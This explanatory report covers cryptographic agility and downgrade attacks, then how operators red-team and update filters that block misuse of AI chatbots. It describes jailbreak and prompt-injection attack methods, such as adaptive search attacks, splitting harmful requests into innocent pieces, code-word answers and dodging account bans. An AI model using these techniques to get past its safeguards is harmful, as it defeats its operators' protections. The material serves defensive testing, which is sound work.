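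If a company's 200 programs all call one shared library that reads its algorithms from one policy file, the company can replace a weakened algorithm by editing that file instead of every program. For each purpose, the policy should list which algorithms to use for new data and, separately, which to accept when reading old data. The company can then stop using an old algorithm for new data years before it stops reading data that uses it.

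Switching to a stronger algorithm can require spare capacity, and the NSA counts processing power and memory as part of cryptographic agility. A message field of exactly 1,184 bytes can hold an ML-KEM-768 public key, but not one for ML-KEM-1024 (1,568 bytes) or FrodoKEM (15,632 bytes). A 32-kilobyte limit would leave room for any of these keys or an SLH-DSA-256s signature. The extra space is negligible on a server. A chip needs enough memory for a second signature-checking program, which the company must request before buying the chip.

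Twice a year, the company can rehearse replacing ML-KEM as if it had failed that morning. Staff switch the test servers to a fallback, then a small part of the live traffic between the data centres, and record how long it takes to decide, make the change and roll it out. If 180 of the 200 programs switch within two hours and the other 20 turn out to have a fixed algorithm, finding those 20 is the most useful result of the exercise.

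The company needs a fallback in place before a weakness is found. For key exchange, OpenSSH still includes an older hybrid built on NTRU Prime, a lattice scheme that uses a different kind of ring from the one Anthropic's attack covers. For signatures, the company should install an SLH-DSA public key on every machine while ML-DSA is still trustworthy.

Staff need a tested way to roll back a replacement, because it may fail. Every program should be able to read the new format before any program starts writing it. Otherwise, files written in the new format are unreadable after a rollback. The version staff return to must also still be safe. If the old algorithm is broken, going back to it restores the service but not the security, so the plan needs a different algorithm to fall back on.

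### How agility can help an attacker

A system that can use several algorithms gives an attacker the chance to choose the weakest. This is a downgrade attack. The attack called Logjam, which researchers published in 2015, worked against TLS 1.2 and older versions:

1. A browser asked a website for an ordinary Diffie–Hellman exchange.
2. An attacker on the network changed the request to ask for a deliberately weak 512-bit version, left over from US export rules of the 1990s.
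3. The server sent 512-bit values and signed them. The signature did not cover the name of the chosen method, so the browser took them for the ordinary kind.
4. The attacker solved the short problem, obtained the keys and forged the final check that should have revealed the change.

After about a week of preparation for a commonly used prime, breaking each connection took around a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Hardly any browser or server still needed the 512-bit option, but many operators had never removed it from their servers.

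In a system designed to switch between cryptographic algorithms, a label identifying the algorithm is dangerous if the recipient relies on it without checking. Some programs that checked signed login tokens read the algorithm's name from the token itself, and in 2015 several turned out to accept tokens labelled as unsigned, which anyone could write. The recipient should decide from its own policy which algorithms to accept, and use the label only to select among them.

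Automatic fallback can also help an attacker. Browsers used to retry failed connections with an older version of the protocol to cope with faulty servers. An attacker could block the first attempts until the browser offered a version with a known flaw. The company should therefore let its systems fall back only to algorithms it still trusts, and treat a sudden rise in failed hybrid connections as a possible attack as well as a possible fault.

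The central policy file should be protected as carefully as the keys, since one altered line could weaken 200 programs at once. Changes should require two people's approval and a signature that doesn't depend on the algorithm being replaced. Each version should be numbered, and machines should reject any version with a lower number than the one they have. Otherwise an attacker could send them last year's file, which has a valid signature and still allows the old algorithms. Administrators who need to roll back a change would then issue the earlier settings as a new version with a higher number.

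Some designers avoid the problem by offering only one set of algorithms. WireGuard, a program for encrypted tunnels, does this, so an attacker cannot make the two ends agree on a weaker option. If one of the algorithms fails, everyone has to install a new version. This approach suits the link between the two data centres, where the company can update both ends on the same night. Its public website has to accept both old and new browsers, so it needs a short list of algorithms, with a removal date for each old one and a test that the server refuses it after that date.

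## Testing whether a defence still stops new attacks

An operator can retrain a filter within a day, much faster than anyone can replace an encryption algorithm. Checking whether the new version works is harder, because nobody can list every attack in advance. The operator has to red-team the system, which means attacking it or hiring others to do so, and the result depends heavily on how hard the testers try.

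### Why a list of old attacks is not enough

The easiest test is to collect known jailbreaks, send them to the system and count how many work. Suppose the operator of the homework helper, which should give hints but never finished answers, has recorded 1,000 tricks that pupils have used. The new filter stops all but five, an attack success rate of 0.5%. This rate covers only the recorded tricks, so a pupil who tries a new one may have a better than 1 in 200 chance of getting an answer.

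But the developer probably trained the filter on these tricks or similar ones, so the test mostly measures whether the filter recognises tricks like those in its training data. The list is also fixed, whereas a pupil whose first trick fails will keep changing it until something works.

Another problem with public lists is that companies block the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test by the research non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote new versions of published jailbreaks based on the same ideas.

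A better score on known attacks can still reflect a real improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a new one.

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture slightly. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fully broke six of nine newly published defences and partly broke a seventh. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence.

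### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations repeated the exercise for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would bring the model closer to the forbidden answer. They require access to the weights, and they are still unreliable because text can only change in whole steps, unlike the brightness of a pixel.
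- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it for the ones that come closest to working.
- Search attacks keep a pool of candidates. A language model produces variations on the best ones, and the program discards the rest.
- Human attackers use their own ingenuity. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

In all three automated families, a program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

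| Kind of defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tested; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Hidden checks the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, every case tested; MELON, 95% |

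The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues also measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used a standard list of fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2% on the same list. The defences were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the attacks.

Knowing the defence's design helped the attacker but wasn't essential. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this check and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

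On a selection of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. The average contestant may not be better than the program, though, because several hundred people had many more chances to think of something unusual.

The results are strong evidence against the original claims, especially because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Automated graders are also models, and an attack can cause one to mark a harmless output as a success. The results don't rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks.

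### Whether unlimited effort is a fair test

An operator could object that real attackers work under tighter limits. Nasr and colleagues put no cap on computing power, and they gave the search attack each filter's confidence score, which a public chatbot would normally hide. They also tested each defence by itself, whereas a commercial service usually has several. A defence that a skilled attacker can break with enough time may still be good enough for a service with other protections.

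The researchers reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, and left measuring the resources needed to break it to later research. Security experts have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. A defence can legitimately rely on attackers not having enough computing power, as encryption does, but only if breaking it would take an enormous amount. The researchers don't count a defence as this kind of protection if a group of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

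The price of such an attack supports them. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, using 64 GPUs for a day costs about $4,600. RAND's security levels assume a budget of $10,000 for an operation by professionals looking for easy targets, so many criminals could afford such an attack.

The reply convincingly answers designers who reported near-zero attack success rates. It is less useful to an operator deciding how much risk remains, because the risk depends on the resources an attack takes and how likely the operator is to notice it. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a useful but limited part of a defence, since they stop unsophisticated attackers, but add that stacking more filters did not solve the underlying problem.

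The study does not show how well a service would resist attacks if it also monitored for suspicious behaviour and banned accounts. Automated attacks can need many attempts. One well-known gradient method uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find one short string. Even if a search needed only 1,000 attempts, an attacker would need about 50 accounts if the operator closed each one after 20 suspicious attempts, and more if closing one account led the operator to the others. The attacker can avoid some of these bans by developing the attack on a private copy of a similar model, although an attack that works there may fail on the real service.

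OpenAI also argues in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that a single bypass rarely leads to severe harm, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, and each jailbreak had a 90% chance of success, the chance of 100 succeeding in a row would be about 0.003%.

A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the attacker can reuse it in every exchange. OpenAI found one with its own automated attacks and tried it on a set of security tasks. With the blocking filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. An evaluation of the model alone would have missed this large effect of the later layers.

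### How long an expert needs

If determined attackers nearly always succeed, the time they need is a better measure of a defence than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. Jailbreaking the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

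AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A pass-or-fail test would have given both systems the same result and hidden the improvement.

The comparison covers only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Among the newest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. An operator who quotes one time for a whole model therefore leaves out how much that time varies by topic.

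Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". It depends on who does the testing, and attackers develop better methods each time defenders improve. AISI's team had probably become more skilled by the time it tested the second system, in which case the 40-fold difference understates the improvement. But the figure comes from only two systems, and luck affects how soon somebody has the right idea. Luck could easily explain a twofold difference, though it is unlikely to explain a 40-fold one.

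The seven hours also measure only how hard the attack was to find the first time. Once someone publishes the method, others can copy it in minutes, as AISI did with the first system, so the operator still has to repair the hole before it spreads.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack contest, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the improvement in robustness to the effort companies put into their safeguards.

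AISI's later results come from tests of cyber misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star, also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

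In the summer of 2026, AISI and OpenAI put GPT-5.6 through several rounds of attack and repair. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Its testers could read the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that checks for violations and the filters' decisions as they happened. Ordinary attackers have none of this access and would need many more attempts, with a greater risk of losing their accounts. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

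These times can't be combined with the earlier pair to show a trend, because the topic and the testers' access were different. But they do show that skilled attackers with good information could still get through some of the best-defended systems in less than a working day.

### What no successes in 3,000 tries proves

Suppose the company with two data centres sends its chatbot 3,000 attacks and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on it.

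If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 3,000 attacks in a test fail, the rule of three puts the attack success rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That may still be too high, because at 0.1% an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

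The tries must also be independent. Suppose the company made its 3,000 tries by testing 30 jailbreaks on 100 requests each. For estimating how likely the next jailbreak is to succeed, $n$ is then closer to 30, and the limit is about 10%.

Most importantly, the limit holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Timm and colleagues, for example, assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings and ways of encoding text. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous subject. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations (1.8%) were universal. An experienced red-teamer then put together 500 combinations from the same blocks, and 231 (46%) were universal.

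A tester who tried only 100 random combinations on that model would have had about a one in six chance of finding no universal jailbreak. Using the rule of three, the tester would then have put the rate below 3%, while the red-teamer's rate was fifteen times as high. An adaptive attacker changes each attempt in response to the last one, so the tries are neither random nor independent, and no number of failed random attacks sets an upper limit on their chance of success.

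Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. None of the 1,000 random combinations of building blocks they tried was universal, so by the rule of three, the share of combinations that are universal is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so if the sample is representative, as many as 300,000 could still be universal.

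Their automated grader adds some uncertainty because it missed 23.6% of the real successes in a check against human judgement. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score 69%, below the 75% threshold. In the company's test of 3,000 attacks, the same miss rate would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.13%.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they are expensive to run. AISI had human experts attack GPT-5.6, and they found universal jailbreaks in every round. Part of the difference may come from AISI's inside access, and OpenAI had fixed the reported vulnerabilities by the time it released the model. Even so, the two results are consistent if the model resists ready-made attacks well but a skilled person can still devise a new one.

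The same caution applies to cost estimates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for the two strongest models. But an expert who charges $200 an hour and succeeds in ten hours would cost only $2,000. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a floor, and it is useful as one because a system that fails against inexpensive, ready-made attacks needs repair before anyone pays for a harder test.

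### A test procedure

The company should begin by writing down which attackers it wants to stop, what access they have and how much they can spend. Otherwise the testers can stop whenever the result looks good, and nobody can compare this year's test with last year's. For its chatbot, the company might choose three hypothetical attackers:

| Attacker | Access | Budget | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
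| Casual user | One free account and attacks from the internet | One afternoon | No forbidden answers |
| Skilled individual | Ten paid accounts, no inside information | 40 hours and $2,000 | No universal jailbreak before the company closes the accounts |
| Expert team | Policy wording and filter decisions | Three people for a month | Record the time to each jailbreak and repair every one |

If the expert team has inside information, it spends less time guessing why an attempt failed, and the company learns what would happen if that information leaked. The test is harsher than real conditions, so the company should always report what access the team had alongside the time it took.

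The company should also define success in advance. For example, a jailbreak might count as universal if it works on at least 75 of 100 forbidden requests that the testers did not use to develop it. The company also needs a set of harmless requests, since a filter that blocks everything would pass any attack test. If a new version stops twice as many attacks but also blocks 5% of ordinary questions, customers may not accept it.

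The testers then attack the whole deployed system, including the model, its filters, the monitoring and the staff who respond to alarms. They should try every route open to customers, such as the website, the programming interface and uploaded files, and should also write attacks in less common languages. A filter that works only on the website won't stop an attack sent through the programming interface. FAR.AI's test used single messages with at most a scripted follow-up, so a company whose model also uses tools would have to add longer tasks.

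Account bans can end a test before the testers have learned anything about the filters. The company can therefore run the test once with bans off, to learn which attacks get past the filters, and once with bans on and ordinary accounts, to learn how many attempts an attacker gets and how long the staff take to notice.

A program can try thousands of variations of an attack every night at little cost, while a person is more likely to come up with a new kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defences, since they often know the weak points best. The company should also bring in outsiders, who don't share the designers' assumptions. People should check a sample of the automated grades, including attacks the grader marked as failures, since any jailbreak it missed would be among them.

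Some of the tests have to stay secret from the people who build the defences. If 1% of the attacks the developers have seen work on the chatbot, but 20% of comparable unseen attacks do, they have tuned it to the attacks they know. Publishing a test causes the same problem, because a model may have learned the material in training. OpenAI suspects that this inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a public test of hacking ability. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another known flaw and used that. OpenAI built a second test from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended.

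Once developers use a secret attack to make a repair, it loses its value as a test of whether the defence stops new attacks. The company should then move it to a list of old attacks and have the testers write a new one. The old attacks are still useful for regression tests, which check that a hole has not reopened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing GPT-6 Astra with both jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and new rounds of automated attacks.

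After each repair, the testers repeat the original attack, try close variations and then look for a new attack, knowing how the repair works. Stopping after the first step is a common mistake. OpenAI's 0% result for its own jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol covered only that step. The company had spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks and hired four private testing organisations, and AISI still found other jailbreaks. The people who found a weakness should also test the final repair. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's discovery, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

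The company should repeat the automated tests after every change to the model, the filters, the instructions or the available tools, even if the change seems unrelated to security. An improvement in one area can come with a decline in another. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology in FAR.AI's expert-made set fell from 10 to none, but the new version had as many or more in each of the other four subjects, which a company testing only biology would have missed.

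Human tests cost more, so the company might run them before each major release and at least twice a year. The twice-yearly minimum matters when the chatbot hasn't changed, because attackers will still have developed new methods.

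## Updating the filters that block misuse

When a test finds a weakness, an operator can fix the model or the filter in front of it. It is usually better to start with the filter. All of a model's abilities depend on the same weights, so training it to refuse one more kind of request may make it worse at something unrelated, and the developer has to test all its abilities again. A filter only has to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones, so the operator can judge it by the share of harmful exchanges it catches and the share of harmless ones it blocks.

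Retraining a filter is quick. The Chinese security company Sangfor sells one with 1.7 billion parameters, and eight GPUs can retrain it in about six hours. If the new version is worse, the operator can restore the old one without changing the model behind it. However, the filter adds a little computing to every exchange and may slow it slightly.

### One update from start to finish

Sangfor updates its filter with SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), the largely automated process that Ming and colleagues describe. One update dealt with the gap a bank had noticed, which let through requests for help with gambling.

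Most operators can't rely on a customer to notice new attacks. Sangfor's security staff also collect them from their own red-team exercises, research papers and online forums. Anthropic looks for jailbreaks with a second set of classifiers, which run offline and are more powerful than the ones that screen live traffic. Offline classifiers can be slow because no user is waiting for them.

Once the staff had confirmed the gambling gap, they wrote a description of it and attached at least 30 examples. Under this description, a request is harmful if it advances gambling, for instance by coaching someone to bet or cheat, but not if it discusses gambling as a social problem or discourages it.

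Three language models then wrote roughly 4,000 training conversations in Chinese and English, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones were also about gambling. If they had been about an unrelated topic, such as the weather, the filter could have learned to block every mention of poker and still looked accurate in training.

A new jailbreak technique needs different examples, because it expresses familiar harmful intent in a new form. SESG derives rewriting rules from the staff's examples and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000, about half of them harmless. The filter is therefore also trained on harmless requests in classical Chinese, and learns not to flag a request for its style alone.

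SESG next checks each conversation's label against the boundary that the staff wrote down and rewrites any faulty labels. It then selects a training set and trains a new filter on that set and the ones from all earlier updates. It starts from the same base model every time instead of modifying the last filter, so a failed update does not affect the next one.

To decide whether the new filter is good enough, SESG uses a score called F1:

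$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{wrongly blocked} + \text{missed}}.$$

On a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, a filter that catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 5 of the harmless ones scores 190/200, or 95%. SESG approves a filter for release if the filter scores at least 95% on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any older one. If the score on the new threat is below 90%, SESG generates new data. If it is between 90% and 95%, SESG adds a round of reinforcement learning that concentrates on the examples the filter still gets wrong. If the filter fails a second time, people take over.

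The gambling update raised the gambling score from 60 to 98.6. On Sangfor's own tests for the three earlier threats, no score fell by more than about a third of a point.

Such tests can't show how a filter will treat millions of ordinary conversations. An operator should therefore run the new version silently on live traffic first, while only the old version's decisions take effect. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did this for a month with a new filter at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). After the silent run, the operator can release the filter to a small share of users, then to everyone, and keep the old version loaded so that switching back takes minutes.

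### How SESG notices a new kind of harm

A harmful request in ordinary wording doesn't look like an attack, so SESG looks for unfamiliar subjects instead. A separate model turns each conversation $x$ into a list of numbers, and conversations with similar meanings point in similar directions. SESG finds the ten training conversations $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$ closest to it and computes a novelty score:

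$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\bigl(1 - \cos(x, x_i)\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors for two conversations point the same way. A conversation whose ten neighbours all have a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.1, and one whose neighbours are all at 0.6 scores 0.4.

SESG scores each training conversation by comparing it with the rest, then keeps any new conversation that scores higher than 99% of them. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, it would keep about 100,000 even if the traffic were exactly like the training data. SESG therefore groups these conversations and shows staff only groups of 30 or more. The staff decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless new subject or noise. SESG misses an attack that appears in only 20 conversations, and Ming and colleagues say that customers still report most gaps of this kind.

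### Training on the filter's own errors

When a threat is unfamiliar, a filter tends either to let harmful requests through or to block harmless ones. Sangfor's original filter let through most harmful requests about gambling, and in the test on role-play jailbreaks it blocked two thirds of the harmless conversations. SESG uses these errors to choose the training data for the next filter.

SESG runs the current filter eight times on each of the 4,000 new conversations. A conversation counts as hard if the filter ever gets it wrong or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard conversations. It also keeps some easy ones, up to half the number of hard ones on the side that the filter handles better and up to a quarter on the other side.

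The published totals imply about 1,104 hard harmless role-play conversations and 570 hard harmful ones. SESG adds 276 easy harmless ones and 285 easy harmful ones, bringing the total to 2,235. This reduces the harmless share from 66% to 62%, so the new filter is less likely to overcorrect and let attacks through.

Ming and colleagues tested this selection by training filters on other mixtures:

| Training data | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless blocked | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless blocked |
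|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original filter) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 conversations | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard ones only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard ones and SESG's choice of easy ones | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| The same with the two rates swapped | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |

Leaving out the easy conversations clearly does harm, but the evidence for favouring one side is weaker. Swapping the rates raised the share of harmless gambling conversations blocked from 1.5% to 8.0%, but made only a small difference on role-play. SESG's selection works about as well as using all 4,000, so its main benefit is a smaller training set. This saving grows with each update, because every update trains on the sets from all earlier ones.

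The extra round of reinforcement learning raised the filter's role-play score from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved its scores on every threat it had already learned. But its score on mathematical-symbol jailbreaks, which SESG had not dealt with yet, fell from 73.2 to 68.7, so repairing a filter against known attacks can evidently weaken it against new ones.

### Speed and limits

An SESG update takes 16 hours: about 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, 5 to write the conversations, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train. Reinforcement learning adds 8. Ming and colleagues call this about a fifth of the 40 to 90 hours that the work took by hand, but 16 to 24 hours could be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths of that time.

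The measured time starts when staff begin work on a threat, so it excludes most of the detection time and any wait for release. If an attack goes unnoticed for ten days, cutting the repair from 65 hours to 20 shortens the exposure window by only about 15%.

Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats, roughly twice the staff's earlier pace of three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write SESG's examples handle poorly. SESG covers only single requests or single exchanges, so it does not address attacks spread over a long conversation.

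The published scores for successive versions show why the filter needs continual updates. The original filter scored 58 on jailbreaks that use mathematical symbols. Five updates for other threats raised that score only to 69, and the sixth, which trained on that attack, raised it to 97. The final filter also scored between 92 and 97 on three attacks that the team rebuilt from academic papers. None of these tests used adaptive attacks.

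### Two alternatives to full retraining

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes much smaller updates. It treats prompts that lie far from its training data as possible new attacks, then trains a few added weights on them and leaves the original weights fixed. The researchers built it on a language model with 137 million parameters after working with an Australian toll-road company on its customer assistant.

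Across ten kinds of jailbreak, AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two prompts to reach its best detection rate. The slowest kind took 38 prompts, and requests translated into Zulu were among the harder ones. Keeping the original weights fixed also helped AdaptiveGuard retain its performance on ordinary prompts, where its median F1 after an update was 85%, compared with 80% when Yang and colleagues retrained every weight.

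These tests were easier than live use in one respect, because every prompt used for an update was a real attack. In live traffic, some unusual prompts are harmless, and somebody has to sort them out before the filter learns to block them. Ming and colleagues found a more basic problem when they ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats. Two kinds of misinformation read like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard did not detect them and never adapted. SESG's developers ran that comparison, but the explanation follows from how AdaptiveGuard works.

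*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) updates its filter without retraining any model. A language model compares each request with a database of known jailbreaks and another of attack strategies summarised from research papers. A second check compares the answer with known harmful answers. If the second check catches an attack that the first missed, GuardrailAgent adds the request to its database. When it started with empty databases, the share of attacks it caught at the input rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

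With full databases, the filter caught 93.9% of attacks and blocked 1.6% of harmless requests. It easily caught attacks that reuse a template, but only 70% to 91% of those from two methods that keep rewriting the prompt. Chang and colleagues tested it in front of three older models with weak safeguards, so the filter's contribution is clear, but the results are weak evidence about current models.

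| | SESG | AdaptiveGuard | GuardrailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an update changes | All the filter's weights | A few added weights | Database entries |
| What starts it | Staff confirm a gap | An unusual prompt | A missed attack or a new publication |
| What it needs | 16 to 24 hours | A median of 2 prompts | About 90 prompts to reach 80% from nothing |
| Main weakness | Long conversations and rare languages | Harm in ordinary wording | Slow and costly checks |

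GuardrailAgent takes about 7 seconds to check a request and another 3.6 to check the answer, at a total cost of up to 0.9 cents. At 10 million exchanges a day, the daily cost would be $60,000 to $90,000. GuardrailAgent makes more sense as a stopgap against a new attack during the day or so it takes to retrain a faster filter.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates training examples for the filters from a "constitution", a written list of what to block and what to allow. To change the policy, Anthropic rewrites the list and generates new examples.

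The first generation of filters, from 2025, used one filter for the question and another for the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways to get past them. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Others had the model write its answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. These attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attacker might still find a version that reduces the model's capability less.

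The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question as the model writes. It needed about 50% more computing than the old pair of filters. Anthropic then put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it. This first classifier can flag harmless exchanges without blocking them, because it only passes them on for a closer check. It passed on about 10% of traffic.

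The latest design replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe. As a model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per word, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

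Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and ordinary classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so they combined the two. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of their two scores. But a probe uses the activations of one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model.

| Design | Serious failures found | Red-team queries | Computing, compared with the first row | Exchanges refused | Refused out of 10 million a day |
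|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5,000 |

A failure counts as serious if one attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the latest design adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23% for the system published in 2025.

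Cunningham and colleagues also report that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% for the system published in 2025 to 0.05% for the latest one, or from 38,000 to 5,000 exchanges in every 10 million. But the old design, when they rebuilt it for comparison, refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new architecture. The latest design refuses somewhat more than the two before it, in return for using much less computing power.

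### What a refusal rate means in practice

Most blocked exchanges are probably harmless, because real attempts to get help with weapons are rare. Suppose 200 of a day's 10 million exchanges are such attempts, and the filter blocks 190 of them. If it blocks 5,000 exchanges in total, the other 4,810, or 96% of those blocked, are harmless.

Someone who sends 20 messages a day would get a refusal about once every 100 days at a refusal rate of 0.05%, and about once every 13 days at 0.38%. Individual rates can differ widely from these averages. A biology teacher may see several refusals a week, while a novelist may never see one. An operator should therefore measure the rate for each subject and group of customers as well as for the whole service.

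Test results also need careful interpretation. If GuardrailAgent's 1.6% false-positive rate applied to all traffic, it would block 160,000 harmless exchanges a day. The actual rate may be lower, however, because a tenth of the harmless test prompts involved role-play, which resembles many jailbreaks and is probably less common in ordinary use.

### Whether the newer filter is really safer

The exchange classifier had 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Its failure rate was less than half the old one, but there were so few failures that the difference could be due to chance.

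At the old rate, the second test should have produced

$$\frac{13}{695{,}000} \times 226{,}000 \approx 4.2$$

failures. If failures occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing 2 or fewer is

$$e^{-4.2}\left(1 + 4.2 + \frac{4.2^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.21.$$

A filter no better than the old one would therefore have done this well about a fifth of the time. The old rate is an estimate from 13 failures, and allowing for that raises the chance to about a quarter, so the counts alone don't establish whether the new filter is better.

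Together, the three newer designs had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Even allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This is better evidence, but the tests used different questions and rewards, and one skilled attacker can cause several failures.

Universal jailbreaks were also harder to find in the newer designs. Red-teamers found four in the old design and reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each. They found one in the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. An estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming found none in the latest design, though the one serious failure took only 30 hours to find. The latest design may still have weaknesses, because the two-stage design without a probe also survived its official test, and experts outside that programme later broke it with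 automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Forgotten attacks and growing refusals

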